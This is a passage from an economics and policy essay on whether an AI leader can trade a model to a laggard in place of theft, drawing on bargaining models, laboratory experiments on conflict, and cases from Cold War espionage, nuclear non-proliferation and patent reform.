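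*On the optimal speed of technology transfer* (Long, Soubeyran and Soubeyran, 2010) also finds that a seller transfers technology more slowly, and less of it in total, if the buyer can leave without penalty. It gives the example of Daewoo, a South Korean company that agreed in 1979 to train workers for Desh, a Bangladeshi shirt maker, in return for 8% of Desh's revenue. Desh cancelled the agreement in 1981, once its staff had learned enough. Its output rose from 43,000 shirts in 1980 to 2.3 million in 1987. Desh then had the same problem, as 115 of the 130 workers Daewoo had trained eventually left to set up their own firms.

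In this model, the buyer's gain from leaving rises at first, as the buyer learns more, and then falls as the technology approaches obsolescence. This later fall might benefit a leader in AI, since a laggard that leaves with an old AI system may soon fall behind if the leader keeps releasing better ones.

### A worked example with theft as the alternative

The transfer model gave the leader 0.82 and a very weak laggard 0.09 without a transfer, and 0.5 each with one. Any fee between 0.32 and 0.41 would therefore have left both better off. Suppose now that the laggard can try to steal the technology if they don't agree, and that it succeeds half the time. A successful theft has the same effect as a free transfer, so each gets 0.5. (This is an illustration, and the chance of success is invented.)

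Without a licence, the leader now expects the average of 0.82 and 0.5, which is 0.66, so it will accept a fee of at least 0.16. The laggard expects about 0.30, so it will pay up to about 0.20. The threat of theft has halved both the lowest fee the leader will accept and the highest fee the laggard will pay, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.09 to less than 0.05.

| Chance that theft succeeds | Lowest fee the leader accepts | Highest fee the laggard pays | Fee if they split the gain |
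|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

These figures leave out the costs of theft and security. If an attempt costs the laggard 0.03, it will pay 0.03 more for a licence that makes the attempt unnecessary. If the leader would spend 0.02 on extra security without a deal, it will accept 0.02 less. The price range then runs from 0.14 to 0.23, about twice as wide as before. Only spending that a deal would avoid counts, so money the laggard has already spent on its intrusion team doesn't raise the price it will pay. If an attempt cost more than about 0.20, the laggard wouldn't make one, so the leader could ignore the threat and refuse any price below 0.32.

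A credible threat of theft therefore lowers the licence fee, which rewards the laggard for building the threat. Raising its chance of successful theft from 0.5 to 0.75 would cut the fee from 0.18 to 0.09, even if it never stole anything. The laggard would be willing to spend up to 0.09 on this, and the leader would be willing to spend up to the same amount to prevent it. This spending corresponds to the arming that accompanied settlements in the one-period models. One advantage of the lower fee is that the laggard might now be able to pay it in advance out of its income of 0.09.

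The range of fees both sides would accept also depends on the quality of the stolen copy. If a successful theft raises the laggard to only a third of the leader's productivity, perhaps because it lacks the engineers to use everything it took, the transfer model leaves each side with 0.33. To avoid this outcome, the leader would accept a fee as low as 0.08, while the laggard would pay up to 0.29 for the complete technology. This much wider range depends on the model's military contest and may not apply to companies, since one that can't make good use of a stolen model is just a weaker competitor.

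A licence for one model also doesn't stop the laggard from threatening to steal a better one that the leader releases a year later. The leader therefore has to maintain its security and the laggard has reason to keep its intrusion team, so neither gets the savings that widened the bargaining range. A licence that covered future models could give the laggard something to lose if the leader caught it stealing.

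### Trial use and missing courts

Hosted access solves much of Arrow's problem for AI models. A laggard can try a model on its own tasks and judge the quality without receiving the weights. An inventor selling a new formula can't offer a trial like this, and neither can a developer selling a training method. The buyer may see the method's results, but can't tell how much the method contributed to them without learning how it works.

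In a free trial, the laggard learns what the AI model can do and may also distill it. The trial is therefore like the partial disclosure in Anton and Yao's 2002 model, except that the leader may not know how much it has disclosed. A few hundred answers might be enough to judge the AI model but too few to distill it, in which case limiting use would solve the problem. The limit would fail if the laggard could open thousands of accounts under false names.

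Most of the payment schemes need a court to verify profits in the blackmail model, verify output under a royalty, or enforce the patents in Arora's bundle. Two companies in the same country can usually rely on one, and the risk of a lawsuit there also makes a licence worth more to a company that could steal the technology instead. Two rival states have no such court, and a company may not get a fair hearing in a rival's country.

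Some of the arrangements don't need an outside enforcer. Long and colleagues assume that the multinational keeps its promises only because it wants a good reputation in other countries. A leader can also collect payment in advance, transfer technology in stages or keep the model on its own computers. But a staged transfer gives the leader no leverage over the laggard after the last stage, and the laggard may be unwilling to depend on hosted access.

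## Laboratory experiments on bargaining under threat

The models so far assume that people work out what is in their interest and act on it. Experimenters can test this assumption by having volunteers play the games for money. They can also set the shadow of the future, which is hard to measure for real governments and companies, by having a computer end the game with a fixed probability after each round. If the chance of another round is 75%, then *d* is 0.75 for a player who cares only about average earnings, and the game lasts four rounds on average.

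### Fights with permanent results

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested the prediction that patient rivals may fight now to avoid the cost of arming later. They recruited 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who each played 12 or 24 matches and changed partners after every match. In each match, two students contested a prize of 100 points a round. Both paid a fixed fee of 30 points, which represented arms. Each then chose once, at the start of the match, between "split" and "flip", neutral words for settling and fighting.

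If both chose to split, each got 50 points a round and kept paying the fee, which left a net 20. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The fight destroyed 30 points of the first round's prize, so the winner netted 40 and the loser lost 30. In any later rounds, the winner got the whole 100 and paid no fee, while the loser got nothing.

| *d* | Average payoff from settling | Average payoff from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
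|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Fighting pays better on average when *d* is above 1/3, and the students fought far more often in those matches. But they fought only slightly more often when *d* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, although this increased the advantage of fighting from 15 points to 75. The effect of *d* was also smaller in the session that began with the longest games, where the fighting rate was 35% for *d* = 0 and 57% for *d* = 0.75.

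The students who responded to *d* mostly seem to have understood why they did. Afterwards, 52 of the 72 said that they had been more likely to fight in longer games and gave a reason. Two thirds of this group had in fact fought more often at both higher values of *d* than at zero, compared with 4 of the other 20. (McBride and Skaperdas acknowledge that the question may have prompted the answer.)

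This was an easy test for the theory in one respect. A student who chose to fight got the same average payoff whatever the partner did, so the decision was close to a private choice between a safe income and a better-paying gamble. The students also could not choose how much to arm. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith and colleagues, 2014) built on this design but let players invest in arms before deciding whether to cooperate. In one of its two models, better-armed players also destroy more when they fight, which makes cooperation more likely.

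Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested the other commitment problem, in which one party is about to become stronger. Thirty-six students played with *d* = 0.3 and 36 with *d* = 0.7. In each pair, one student proposed how to divide a resource worth 1 a round, and the other accepted or rejected the proposal. After a rejection, each student paid 0.2, and a random draw gave one of them the resource for the rest of the game. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning this draw in the first round and a 70% chance in later rounds, so the responder was stronger only in the first round.

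With *d* = 0.7, fighting in the first round is worth about 2.13 to the responder. Accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if the proposer offers the entire first-round resource, so the responder should reject every offer. With *d* = 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.80, and an offer of 0.73 is enough to prevent it.

The results were in the predicted direction, but the effect was much smaller than the theory implies. Once the students had some experience, responders rejected 63% of first-round offers when *d* = 0.7 and 51% when *d* = 0.3. That difference alone is weak evidence (*p* = 0.08). The difference was clearer among offers of at least 0.7, of which responders rejected 61% when *d* = 0.7 and 35% when *d* = 0.3. Responders rejected so many offers when *d* = 0.3 partly because proposers offered too little, an average of 0.63.

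Experience seems to have mattered, because the overall rejection rates were almost the same (54% and 55%) the first time through the game. Tingley also had a game theory class play with *d* = 0.7. Students who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject offers than those who hadn't, but the margin of error included zero.

### Rivals who can retaliate

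Dal Bó found in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) that a longer future made people more cooperative. Dal Bó ran the experiment in the same laboratory that McBride and Skaperdas later used, with the same three values of *d*. The students played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, each got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. Students cooperated 9% of the time in one-round games and 38% with *d* = 0.75.

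Students in Dal Bó's open-ended games seem to have responded to the threat of retaliation and not just to the length of the game. Students who were told exactly how many rounds they would play cooperated less from the start than those in open-ended games of the same average length, and in the last round they cooperated about as rarely as students in one-round games.

A second version of the game paid each student 75 points for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection. If players punish a defection by never cooperating again, cooperation is worthwhile when *d* is at least 0.45 in this version and 0.54 in the first. With *d* = 0.5, both students cooperated almost 19% of the time in the second version and less than 3% in the first.

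The results are opposite mainly because a player who suffers a defection in Dal Bó's game can retaliate in the next round, while the loser of a fight in McBride and Skaperdas's game is eliminated. The winner then faces no punishment and no longer has to pay for arms. If a fight in their game decided only one round, then with *d* = 0.75 a student who fought once and settled afterward would average 65 points, compared with 80 from settling throughout. Fighting earns more on average in the actual game because its result is permanent. The result is also permanent in Tingley's game, where the responder fights to use its strength before losing it.

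The designs also differ in other ways. McBride and Skaperdas's students made only one choice per match and could not disarm, so they had no chance to build the kind of cooperation that Dal Bó observed. An experiment that changed only the loser's fate would be a cleaner test.

AI theft is closer to Dal Bó's game because the victim can usually retaliate, but the students who played that game always learned what their partner had done. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette in which players cooperated less as their information about each other's behaviour became less reliable. In another, by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, players cooperated 55% of the time with a fixed partner and 6% of the time when they changed partners every round. A developer that can't detect theft, or faces a different thief each time, should therefore expect little protection from repeated dealings.

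### Unequal strength and the way parties bargain

A leader and a laggard may also differ greatly in strength. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, studied how this affects bargaining. In their main treatments, 288 students in Munich each played 30 rounds, with randomly changing partners, for a prize of 549 points a round. If a pair failed to agree, both students chose how much effort to put into a contest with *m* = 1. A unit of effort cost the two students 4 and 5 points in nearly equal pairs, and 2 and 7 points in very unequal pairs.

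Some pairs of students received a fixed proposal and fought unless both accepted it. In other pairs, each student demanded a share of the prize without knowing the other's demand, and they fought if the demands added up to more than the prize.

| Relative strength | Fixed proposal | Conflict with fixed proposal | Conflict with free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 305 and 244 | 33.6% | 26.9% |
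| Very unequal | 427 and 122 | 35.9% | 53.2% |

Players interested only in money should have accepted the proposals every time. Inequality did not significantly change how often pairs fought over a fixed proposal, but it doubled the rate of conflict when pairs made their own demands.

When two students were nearly equal in strength, an equal split was an obvious compromise, and about half the pairs chose it. Very unequal pairs had no obvious compromise, and the stronger student had little reason to be moderate, earning an average of 312 points from agreement and 319 from fighting. The weaker student earned an average of 178 from agreement and about 3 from fighting. Even so, weaker students rejected fixed proposals more often, turning down about 30% in nearly equal pairs and 33% in very unequal ones, while stronger students rejected about 9% in both. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some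 people will give up money for a chance to come out ahead of their rival.

In further treatments, proposals that didn't reflect the players' strength did worse. The weaker student rejected the 427–122 division 62% of the time when the economists offered it to nearly equal pairs, and the stronger student rejected 305–244 45% of the time when they offered it to very unequal pairs. Only suggesting a division before students made their demands hardly helped, and very unequal pairs still fought 51% of the time.

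Other experiments suggest that inequality need not cause conflict. Schaller and Skaperdas describe one by Sieberg and colleagues in which students took turns making offers and greater inequality did not lead to more fighting. In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Sheremeta and co-authors let players settle their dispute with a random device. Having this option reduced conflict even between substantially unequal players.

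For AI, this is some reason to prefer a fixed price or a third party's proposal over open haggling between a leader and a much weaker laggard. But the fixed proposals in the main Munich treatments gave each student a share equal to their predicted chance of winning, and that rule encourages heavy arming in the one-period models. The students could not respond by arming because the experimenters assigned their strengths at random, but real developers could.

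### Side payments and broken promises

One side can also pay the other not to fight. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013), 104 American undergraduates competed in pairs for a prize of 60 points, changing partners every round. In one group, each student just decided how much to spend on winning. In the other two groups, one student could first offer the other a payment. If the payment was binding, accepting it ended the dispute and the proposer kept the prize. If it was non-binding, the recipient could take the money and fight anyway.

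| Result | No payments | Non-binding payments | Binding payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that avoided conflict | 0% | 14% | 68% |
| Average spending per side in a fight | 29.3 | 24.0 | 26.5 |
| Joint earnings per pair | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |
| Predicted joint earnings | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Students who fought without the option of a payment spent almost twice the predicted 15 points each, which used up nearly the entire prize. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, cite a review in which people spent significantly more than predicted in 28 of 30 conflict experiments. The equilibrium formulas in earlier sections may therefore understate how much real rivals would spend.

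Recipients should have accepted any binding offer above 15 points, but they rejected about a third of all binding offers. The average rejected offer was 23.3 points, while students in that group averaged only about 3.5 from fighting. Kimbrough and Sheremeta think some students may have enjoyed winning for its own sake, and others may have resented a proposer who got the better role by chance. In *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (2014), the two economists made students earn that role, which made pairs 44% more likely to avoid conflict. A laggard might likewise accept a higher price from a leader if it thinks the leader earned its position.

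Of these cases, the non-binding payments are most like an AI licence that no court will enforce. In theory, nobody should offer such a payment, because the recipient will always accept it and fight anyway. In the experiment, proposers offered a payment more than two thirds of the time, and a few recipients chose not to fight in return. Most of the benefit came from less intense fights. When a recipient accepted a payment and still fought, the two sides spent an average of 24.9 and 22.9, compared with 26.8 and 28.6 after a rejected offer.

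People may keep promises more often if they expect to meet again. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues had 198 students play 30 rounds each with a fixed partner. A coin flip provisionally gave one of them an indivisible prize of 100 points, but either could refuse the result and fight. The loser of the flip would get nothing by accepting the result but could expect 25 points from fighting, so the standard prediction is that losers always refuse. Some pairs had to use the coin, others could choose whether to use it, and a third group could choose to use it at a cost of 5 points per player.

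| Result | Compulsory, free | Optional, free | Optional, 5 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that used the coin | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Of these, pairs that accepted the result | 54% | 58% | 76% |
| All pairs that avoided conflict | 54% | 41% | 20% |

A pair that always accepted the coin flip would average 50 points each per round, twice the predicted payoff from fighting, so many students had good reason to accept losing some rounds. The fee seems to have discouraged people who didn't intend to keep their word, and pairs who had paid it were more likely to accept the result. Kimbrough and colleagues conclude that designers should make sure the parties are invested in the process. But the fee also put off most pairs, and the free, compulsory version prevented the most fights. For AI, an entry fee might help a leader identify reliable customers, but it would not deal with the laggards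 who stayed out.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment on Schelling's idea that a bargainer may benefit from giving up some freedom of choice. For example, a developer that had publicly bound itself not to sell below a certain price might get better terms from a buyer who believed it, or might lose the sale.

### How far the results carry over to AI

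These experiments show that some people fight for a permanent advantage and reject good offers. The rates are weak evidence about AI, because they depend on the payoffs and odds that the experimenters chose. McBride and Skaperdas's students knew that they had an even chance of winning, while a laggard can only guess at its chance of stealing a model's weights.

The stakes were also tiny. In two of McBride and Skaperdas's three sessions, losing a fight cost a student 75 cents, and the economists had given every student enough money at the start to cover such losses. Someone willing to risk 75 cents might not risk a company or a war.

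It's harder to say how governments and companies would differ from students. Governments and companies have advisers and more time to think, which might make them less likely to reject a good offer out of resentment. But better reasoning could lead to more conflict, since the students who best understood McBride and Skaperdas's game were more likely to fight when fighting was profitable. Tingley knows of no clear reason why political leaders would respond to *d* in the opposite way to students, but proposes testing other people, such as military officers. Groups may also behave differently from individuals. *Do groups fight more?* (Ke, Morath and Seelos, 2023) examines this question in the laboratory.

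The biggest difference from AI theft is that a student who won a fight took the prize from the other player, whereas a developer whose AI model is copied still has the model and remains a rival. McBride and Skaperdas's result is therefore not evidence that patient laggards will steal. None of these games allowed secret theft either. Even when payments were non-binding, the proposer knew when the recipient had chosen to fight. A closer test would let one player sell access to something it keeps, and let the other buy access, copy it secretly or do both, with some chance that the seller discovers the copying.

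## Evidence from nuclear, Cold War and industrial technology

Governments and companies have faced the same choices as the students in the laboratory, with much larger stakes, and some have stolen from partners while trading with them. In the cases below, agreed transfer may have replaced theft, happened alongside it or enabled it.

### The offer to the Soviet Union

The United States had to decide whether to share the atomic bomb before it had finished building one. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their governments would keep collaborating after the war, and rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, two of Roosevelt's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, doubted that secrecy would work for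 long and thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed that countries freely exchange all their scientific information, under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and plant.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, came to hold a similar view. In July 1945 he had wanted to go slowly on sharing until the Soviet government gave its citizens more rights. In September, he wrote in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) that using the bomb as leverage would not bring about such changes and that the United States should approach the Soviet Union directly. He warned that if it negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would become more suspicious and try harder to build their own. Stimson thought that whether the Soviets were willing partners when they succeeded mattered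 more than whether they took four years or twenty.

Stimson proposed offering the Soviet Union civilian atomic technology in return for restraint. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would stop developing the bomb, the Americans would lock up the bombs they had, and the three countries would share commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy. Robert Patterson, who soon succeeded Stimson, supported the plan in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and pointed out that it did not include the secrets of making the weapon.

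Truman never made the direct approach that Stimson wanted. Instead, in June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous atomic activities, carry out inspections, and impose penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once these controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first, and the talks failed.

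The theft came before the Baruch Plan. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The plan's failure therefore cannot explain the spying, although it may help explain the arms race that followed. Nobody can say whether Stimson's offer would have done better, and the Soviet Union could have accepted the civilian technology and gone on spying.

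The agreement with Britain did not last either, even though the two countries were allies. Roosevelt and Churchill had said that collaboration would continue until both governments agreed to end it. Congress ended most of it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An AI laggard that relies on a leader's promise of future access runs the same risk, because a later government may not honour the promise.

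### Civilian nuclear help in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made a bargain like Stimson's permanent. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and can expect help with it. (The states with weapons also promised to work towards disarmament.)

Some civilian technology is very close to military technology. Enrichment and reprocessing plants that make reactor fuel can also make the material for a bomb's core. Carnegie Endowment (2017) recounts how the United States has tried to keep this technology even from its closest partners. In 2004 President George W. Bush called on supplier countries to stop selling it to states that didn't already have it, but the suppliers couldn't agree. The Obama administration then tried to attach conditions to some of its nuclear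 agreements.

Less sensitive nuclear assistance may also be risky. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that states that receive civilian nuclear assistance, even training for scientists or research reactors, are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. In the best-known example, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

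The statistical result is hard to interpret because suppliers choose their customers. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers signed them mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally. A state that a great power wants to strengthen often has dangerous enemies, and it might want nuclear weapons because of them even if nobody helps it with reactors. The Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's later book lists American help to Iran before 1979, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. All three recipients had serious rivals.

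The political scientist Nicholas Miller disputes the conclusion itself in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a civilian programme makes a state technically better able to build a bomb. But he argues that it also attracts attention, which makes other countries more likely to discover a weapons programme, and that it gives the state more to lose from sanctions. If he is right, a transfer can restrain a recipient while making it more capable, provided the supplier can monitor the recipient and cut off supply.

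### Paying a state not to build weapons

Political scientists have modelled the bargain more directly. William Spaniel asks why a state would accept concessions instead of building a bomb, and why its rival would keep making them. His answer is that the deal holds because the state can still build the bomb if the concessions stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that two states share 100 a year forever, with a discount factor of *d* = 0.9. The weaker state now gets 20 a year. If it built a bomb, at a one-time cost of 100, it could demand 50 a year from next year on. Building is well worth the cost, so the weaker state will build unless its rival gives it a larger share.

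If the rival gives it *x* a year, the state can either take *x* every year and never build, which is worth 10*x*, or take *x* this year, build secretly and get 50 a year afterwards, which is worth *x* − 100 + 450. It prefers the deal if *x* is at least 38.9. At 38.9, the rival keeps 61.1 a year, worth 611. Without the deal, the rival would keep 80 this year but only 50 a year later, worth 530. Both sides do better with the deal, and neither gains by breaking it.

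| Cost of building the bomb | Yearly payment that prevents it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.9 | No deal, because the rival would rather keep 80 for one more year |
| 100 | 38.9 | Deal |
| 200 | 27.8 | Deal |
| 300 | None beyond the present 20 | No bomb and no need for a deal |

In this example, a deal is possible when the bomb costs between 27 and 270. If it costs less than 27, the rival has to pay the state almost as much as the state could demand with the bomb, so the rival gains little by preventing it. This suggests that an AI leader would gain little by paying a laggard not to steal, unless strong security makes theft expensive.

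The deal also depends on the state keeping its option to build. If the rival expects that it could easily destroy the weapons programme in a few years, the shift in power creates a commitment problem, and the state will build while it can. Spaniel explains the Soviet decision to build a bomb this way. The United States was too exhausted by war to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, but the Soviet government had reason to fear a later attack.

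Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe study a rival that has incomplete information about a weapons programme and may attack when it thinks the programme is close to success. Better intelligence can reduce the payment needed for a deal. In the example with a cost of 100, suppose the rival has an even chance of discovering the work and destroying it at little cost, after which the state gets 20 a year again. The payment needed then falls from 38.9 to 23.9. But the threat of attack has to be believable, and mistaken intelligence could lead the rival to attack a state that has no weapons programme.

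North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States shows how a deal can leave another route open. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors. In 2002 the American government accused it of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, for which it had obtained equipment from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and the deal collapsed. The freeze had worked on the plants that inspectors could see. (The promised reactors were also years behind schedule, so North Korea had its own reasons to doubt the agreement.)

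### What the Soviet Union bought and what it stole

The Cold War offers better evidence on whether trade replaces theft, because the Soviet Union did a great deal of both. Hanson, in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, distinguishes "negotiable" channels, such as buying machinery or licences, from "non-negotiable" ones, such as copying and espionage. The Soviet Union relied mainly on non-negotiable channels for most of Stalin's rule, and legal trade grew after his death in 1953. Soviet factory managers liked Western suppliers, who delivered on time and serviced what they sold. But planners rationed foreign currency, and Western governments restricted sales of military and dual-use goods through a committee called CoCom.

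More trade did not end Soviet spying. In *Duping the Soviets* (1996), Gus Weiss, a former American official, describes how the Soviet Union sought credit and technology through better relations with the West in the 1970s while its intelligence services ran a large and successful effort to steal technology. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom the French called "Farewell", provided the proof in 1981 with photographs of 4,000 KGB documents.

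A public CIA report of April 1982, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), describes a single Soviet committee that decided how to spend scarce foreign currency on Western technology. If the committee couldn't get something openly, it asked the intelligence services to steal it. For these goods, espionage was a substitute for trade that Western governments had forbidden, which suggests that selling them would have removed one reason to steal them.

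Technology that the Soviet Union bought abroad also strengthened its military. Its Kama truck factory took seven years to build and used more than $1.5 billion worth of American and West European equipment and technology. By the early 1980s, Soviet forces were driving Kama trucks in Afghanistan. American grinding machines that the Soviet Union bought legally in the 1970s helped it make precision bearings for missile guidance sooner than it otherwise could have. The Soviet Union also bought two huge floating dry docks for civilian use and sent both to the navy. Camacho and colleagues modelled dual-use transfers of this kind.

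Trade and scientific exchange also gave spies better access. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes Soviet "acceptance engineers", whom Western manufacturers let into their factories for a year or more to check the quality of Soviet orders. Some were intelligence officers, and others stole technical data for them. In the classified *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the CIA wrote that the Soviets valued scientific agreements mainly for direct access to technology. One East European intelligence service invited American professors to teach in order to try to recruit them, but a defector said recruitment was often unnecessary because the scientists talked so freely.

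The 1985 report gives figures from the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, which collected requests from weapons designers. The commission's collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980. Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60 to 70 percent of all the satisfied requests in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and about 90 percent of those that the Soviets considered most significant. The trade ministry met about 15 percent of the total. Scientific bodies, which mostly worked openly, met about 20 percent of the total but only 5 percent of the most significant. (The shares overlap because several agencies could help with one request.)

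These percentages do not show how theft compared with ordinary trade, because they leave out most legal imports, including projects like the Kama factory. The commission mainly wanted single samples and documents for military research, so it used intelligence services more often than a buyer of factory equipment would. The figures also leave out a separate programme that bought production machinery in bulk, often through front companies and false export papers, and obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics in about ten years. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that the collectors obtained each year were unclassified, so the intelligence services did not only steal secrets.

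### How far to trust the American reports

The CIA had reasons to make the threat look large. The Reagan administration was asking for tighter export controls and more counterintelligence, and both reports supported those policies. The 1985 report has no named authors, but Robert Gates, then a deputy director of the CIA, sent a copy to a correspondent. *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, which accompanied it, remarks that the report's graphics and style might look familiar.

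The Soviet figures in the reports may also be too high, because officials were describing their own successes to their superiors. The commission recorded savings of about 1.4 billion rubles in research costs for 1976–80. But it set aside about half a billion rubles a year to buy samples and documents, or 2.5 billion over five years. If the collectors had spent all of it, the programme would have cost more than it saved on this measure. The comparison is rough because the savings leave out capital costs and the value of getting weapons sooner.

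The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) was more sceptical. Its expert panel confirmed that the Soviet effort was massive and often effective, and that espionage was the most significant channel. But while the 1985 report had credited Western equipment with cutting the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6, the panel thought the Soviet Union was on average 5–10 years behind in most dual-use technology and didn't seem to be catching up. It suggested that relying on copies, which were generally out of date, might even have helped to keep the Soviet Union behind.

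The panel's evidence also bears on whether refusing to sell increases theft. About 70 percent of the items the Soviets acquired were under Western export controls. This share was much the same in 1976–80 as in the next five years, when the controls were stricter. The CIA had predicted that shortages of foreign currency and limits on scientific visits would make the Soviets rely more on espionage. The number of satisfied requests did rise, to a projected 5,000 or more, but the number of Soviet weapons projects also rose. The figures therefore don't show whether the increase came from the controls or from growing demand.

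A leader that discovers theft can sometimes sabotage what the thief takes. According to Weiss, after Vetrov revealed what the KGB wanted, the CIA arranged for the KGB to receive defective designs and components. Thieves can't complain to the supplier, and after receiving a few defective items they may distrust even the genuine ones. A licensed buyer is less likely to be sabotaged because the seller wants its business.

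### What espionage did for East German industry

The best measurement of the benefits of theft comes from the records of the Stasi, the East German secret police. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the Stasi's database of information its sources had gathered abroad. The database covers 189,725 pieces of information, with their dates and the sources' code names, according to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*. Researchers could study it only because the East German state had collapsed.

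The economists measured how much information the Stasi obtained for each industry between 1970 and 1989 and compared this with changes in the gap between East and West Germany in total factor productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used. The gap narrowed more in industries that received more information. They estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry was half as productive as West German industry, it would have been about 43 percent as productive without the spying.

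(A 2017 draft by Glitz and Meyersson states the result differently: the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. ITIF (2022), an American technology think tank, cites an estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points. This describes an increase in theft, not the total effect of espionage.)

Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. The gain was especially large in industries already close to the West German technological frontier, which fits the transfer model's emphasis on absorption. For AI, both findings suggest that one important theft by a capable laggard could matter more than many small ones.

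The Stasi did not choose its targets at random, and some of the productivity gain may have come from extra money and better engineers if the government also gave these to the industries it spied for. A draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* reports that the result holds after accounting for other measures of technology transfer, which makes legal imports a less likely explanation. But the study offers little evidence on whether more trade would have reduced the spying. It shows that East Germany benefited from theft, which gives a state reason to continue even if it can buy some of the same technology.

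### Patent reform and licensing

If stronger legal protection makes copying less attractive, companies should be more willing to transfer technology. *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* (Branstetter, Fisman and Foley, 2006) tests this by comparing what foreign affiliates of American multinationals paid their parent companies for technology before and after patent reforms in 16 countries between 1982 and 1999.

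These royalty payments rose when countries strengthened patent protection. They rose by more than 30 percent for affiliates of companies that had used patents heavily before the reforms and so should care most about them. The affiliates also spent more on research, and foreigners filed more patents, so it seems likely that more technology moved, rather than that the parents simply charged more for the same technology. NBER's *Intellectual Property Rights and International Technology Transfer* sets out the objection of critics that such reforms also transfer income from poorer countries to patent holders in rich ones.

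The main weakness of this evidence for bargaining between a leader and a laggard is that the affiliates weren't rivals. A parent company controls its affiliate and shares its profits, so it has much less to fear from a transfer than an AI developer licensing to a competitor does. The reforms may still have made transfers to affiliates safer by making it harder for departing employees or local partners to copy the technology. Governments also chose when to reform, perhaps as part of a wider opening to foreign investment that would have increased royalties anyway. The comparison between companies that used patents heavily and those that didn't makes this less likely to explain the whole result, because a general opening should have affected both.

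This is the clearest statistical support for the idea that enforceable protection encourages agreed technology transfer. The study of patent flows under sanctions covered rival countries but couldn't measure the effect of legal protection.

### Technology in return for access to China's market

China has often required foreign companies to hand over technology in return for permission to sell there, a policy economists call quid pro quo. This comes closer to a deal between rivals. *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (2015), a summary for general readers, reports that large multinationals usually agree because the Chinese market is so valuable to them, and that many transfer the technology through joint ventures with Chinese companies.

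*Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) uses a model of the world economy to estimate the effects of China's policy of requiring foreign companies to share technology in return for market access. Companies in the model invest in "technology capital", know-how they can use in many places at once, and China gets part of it. The economists based the assumed terms of the exchange on Chinese patent records. Adding the policy made the model fit the data on international investment significantly better. In the model, China gains a lot from the policy, and the countries that invest there lose.

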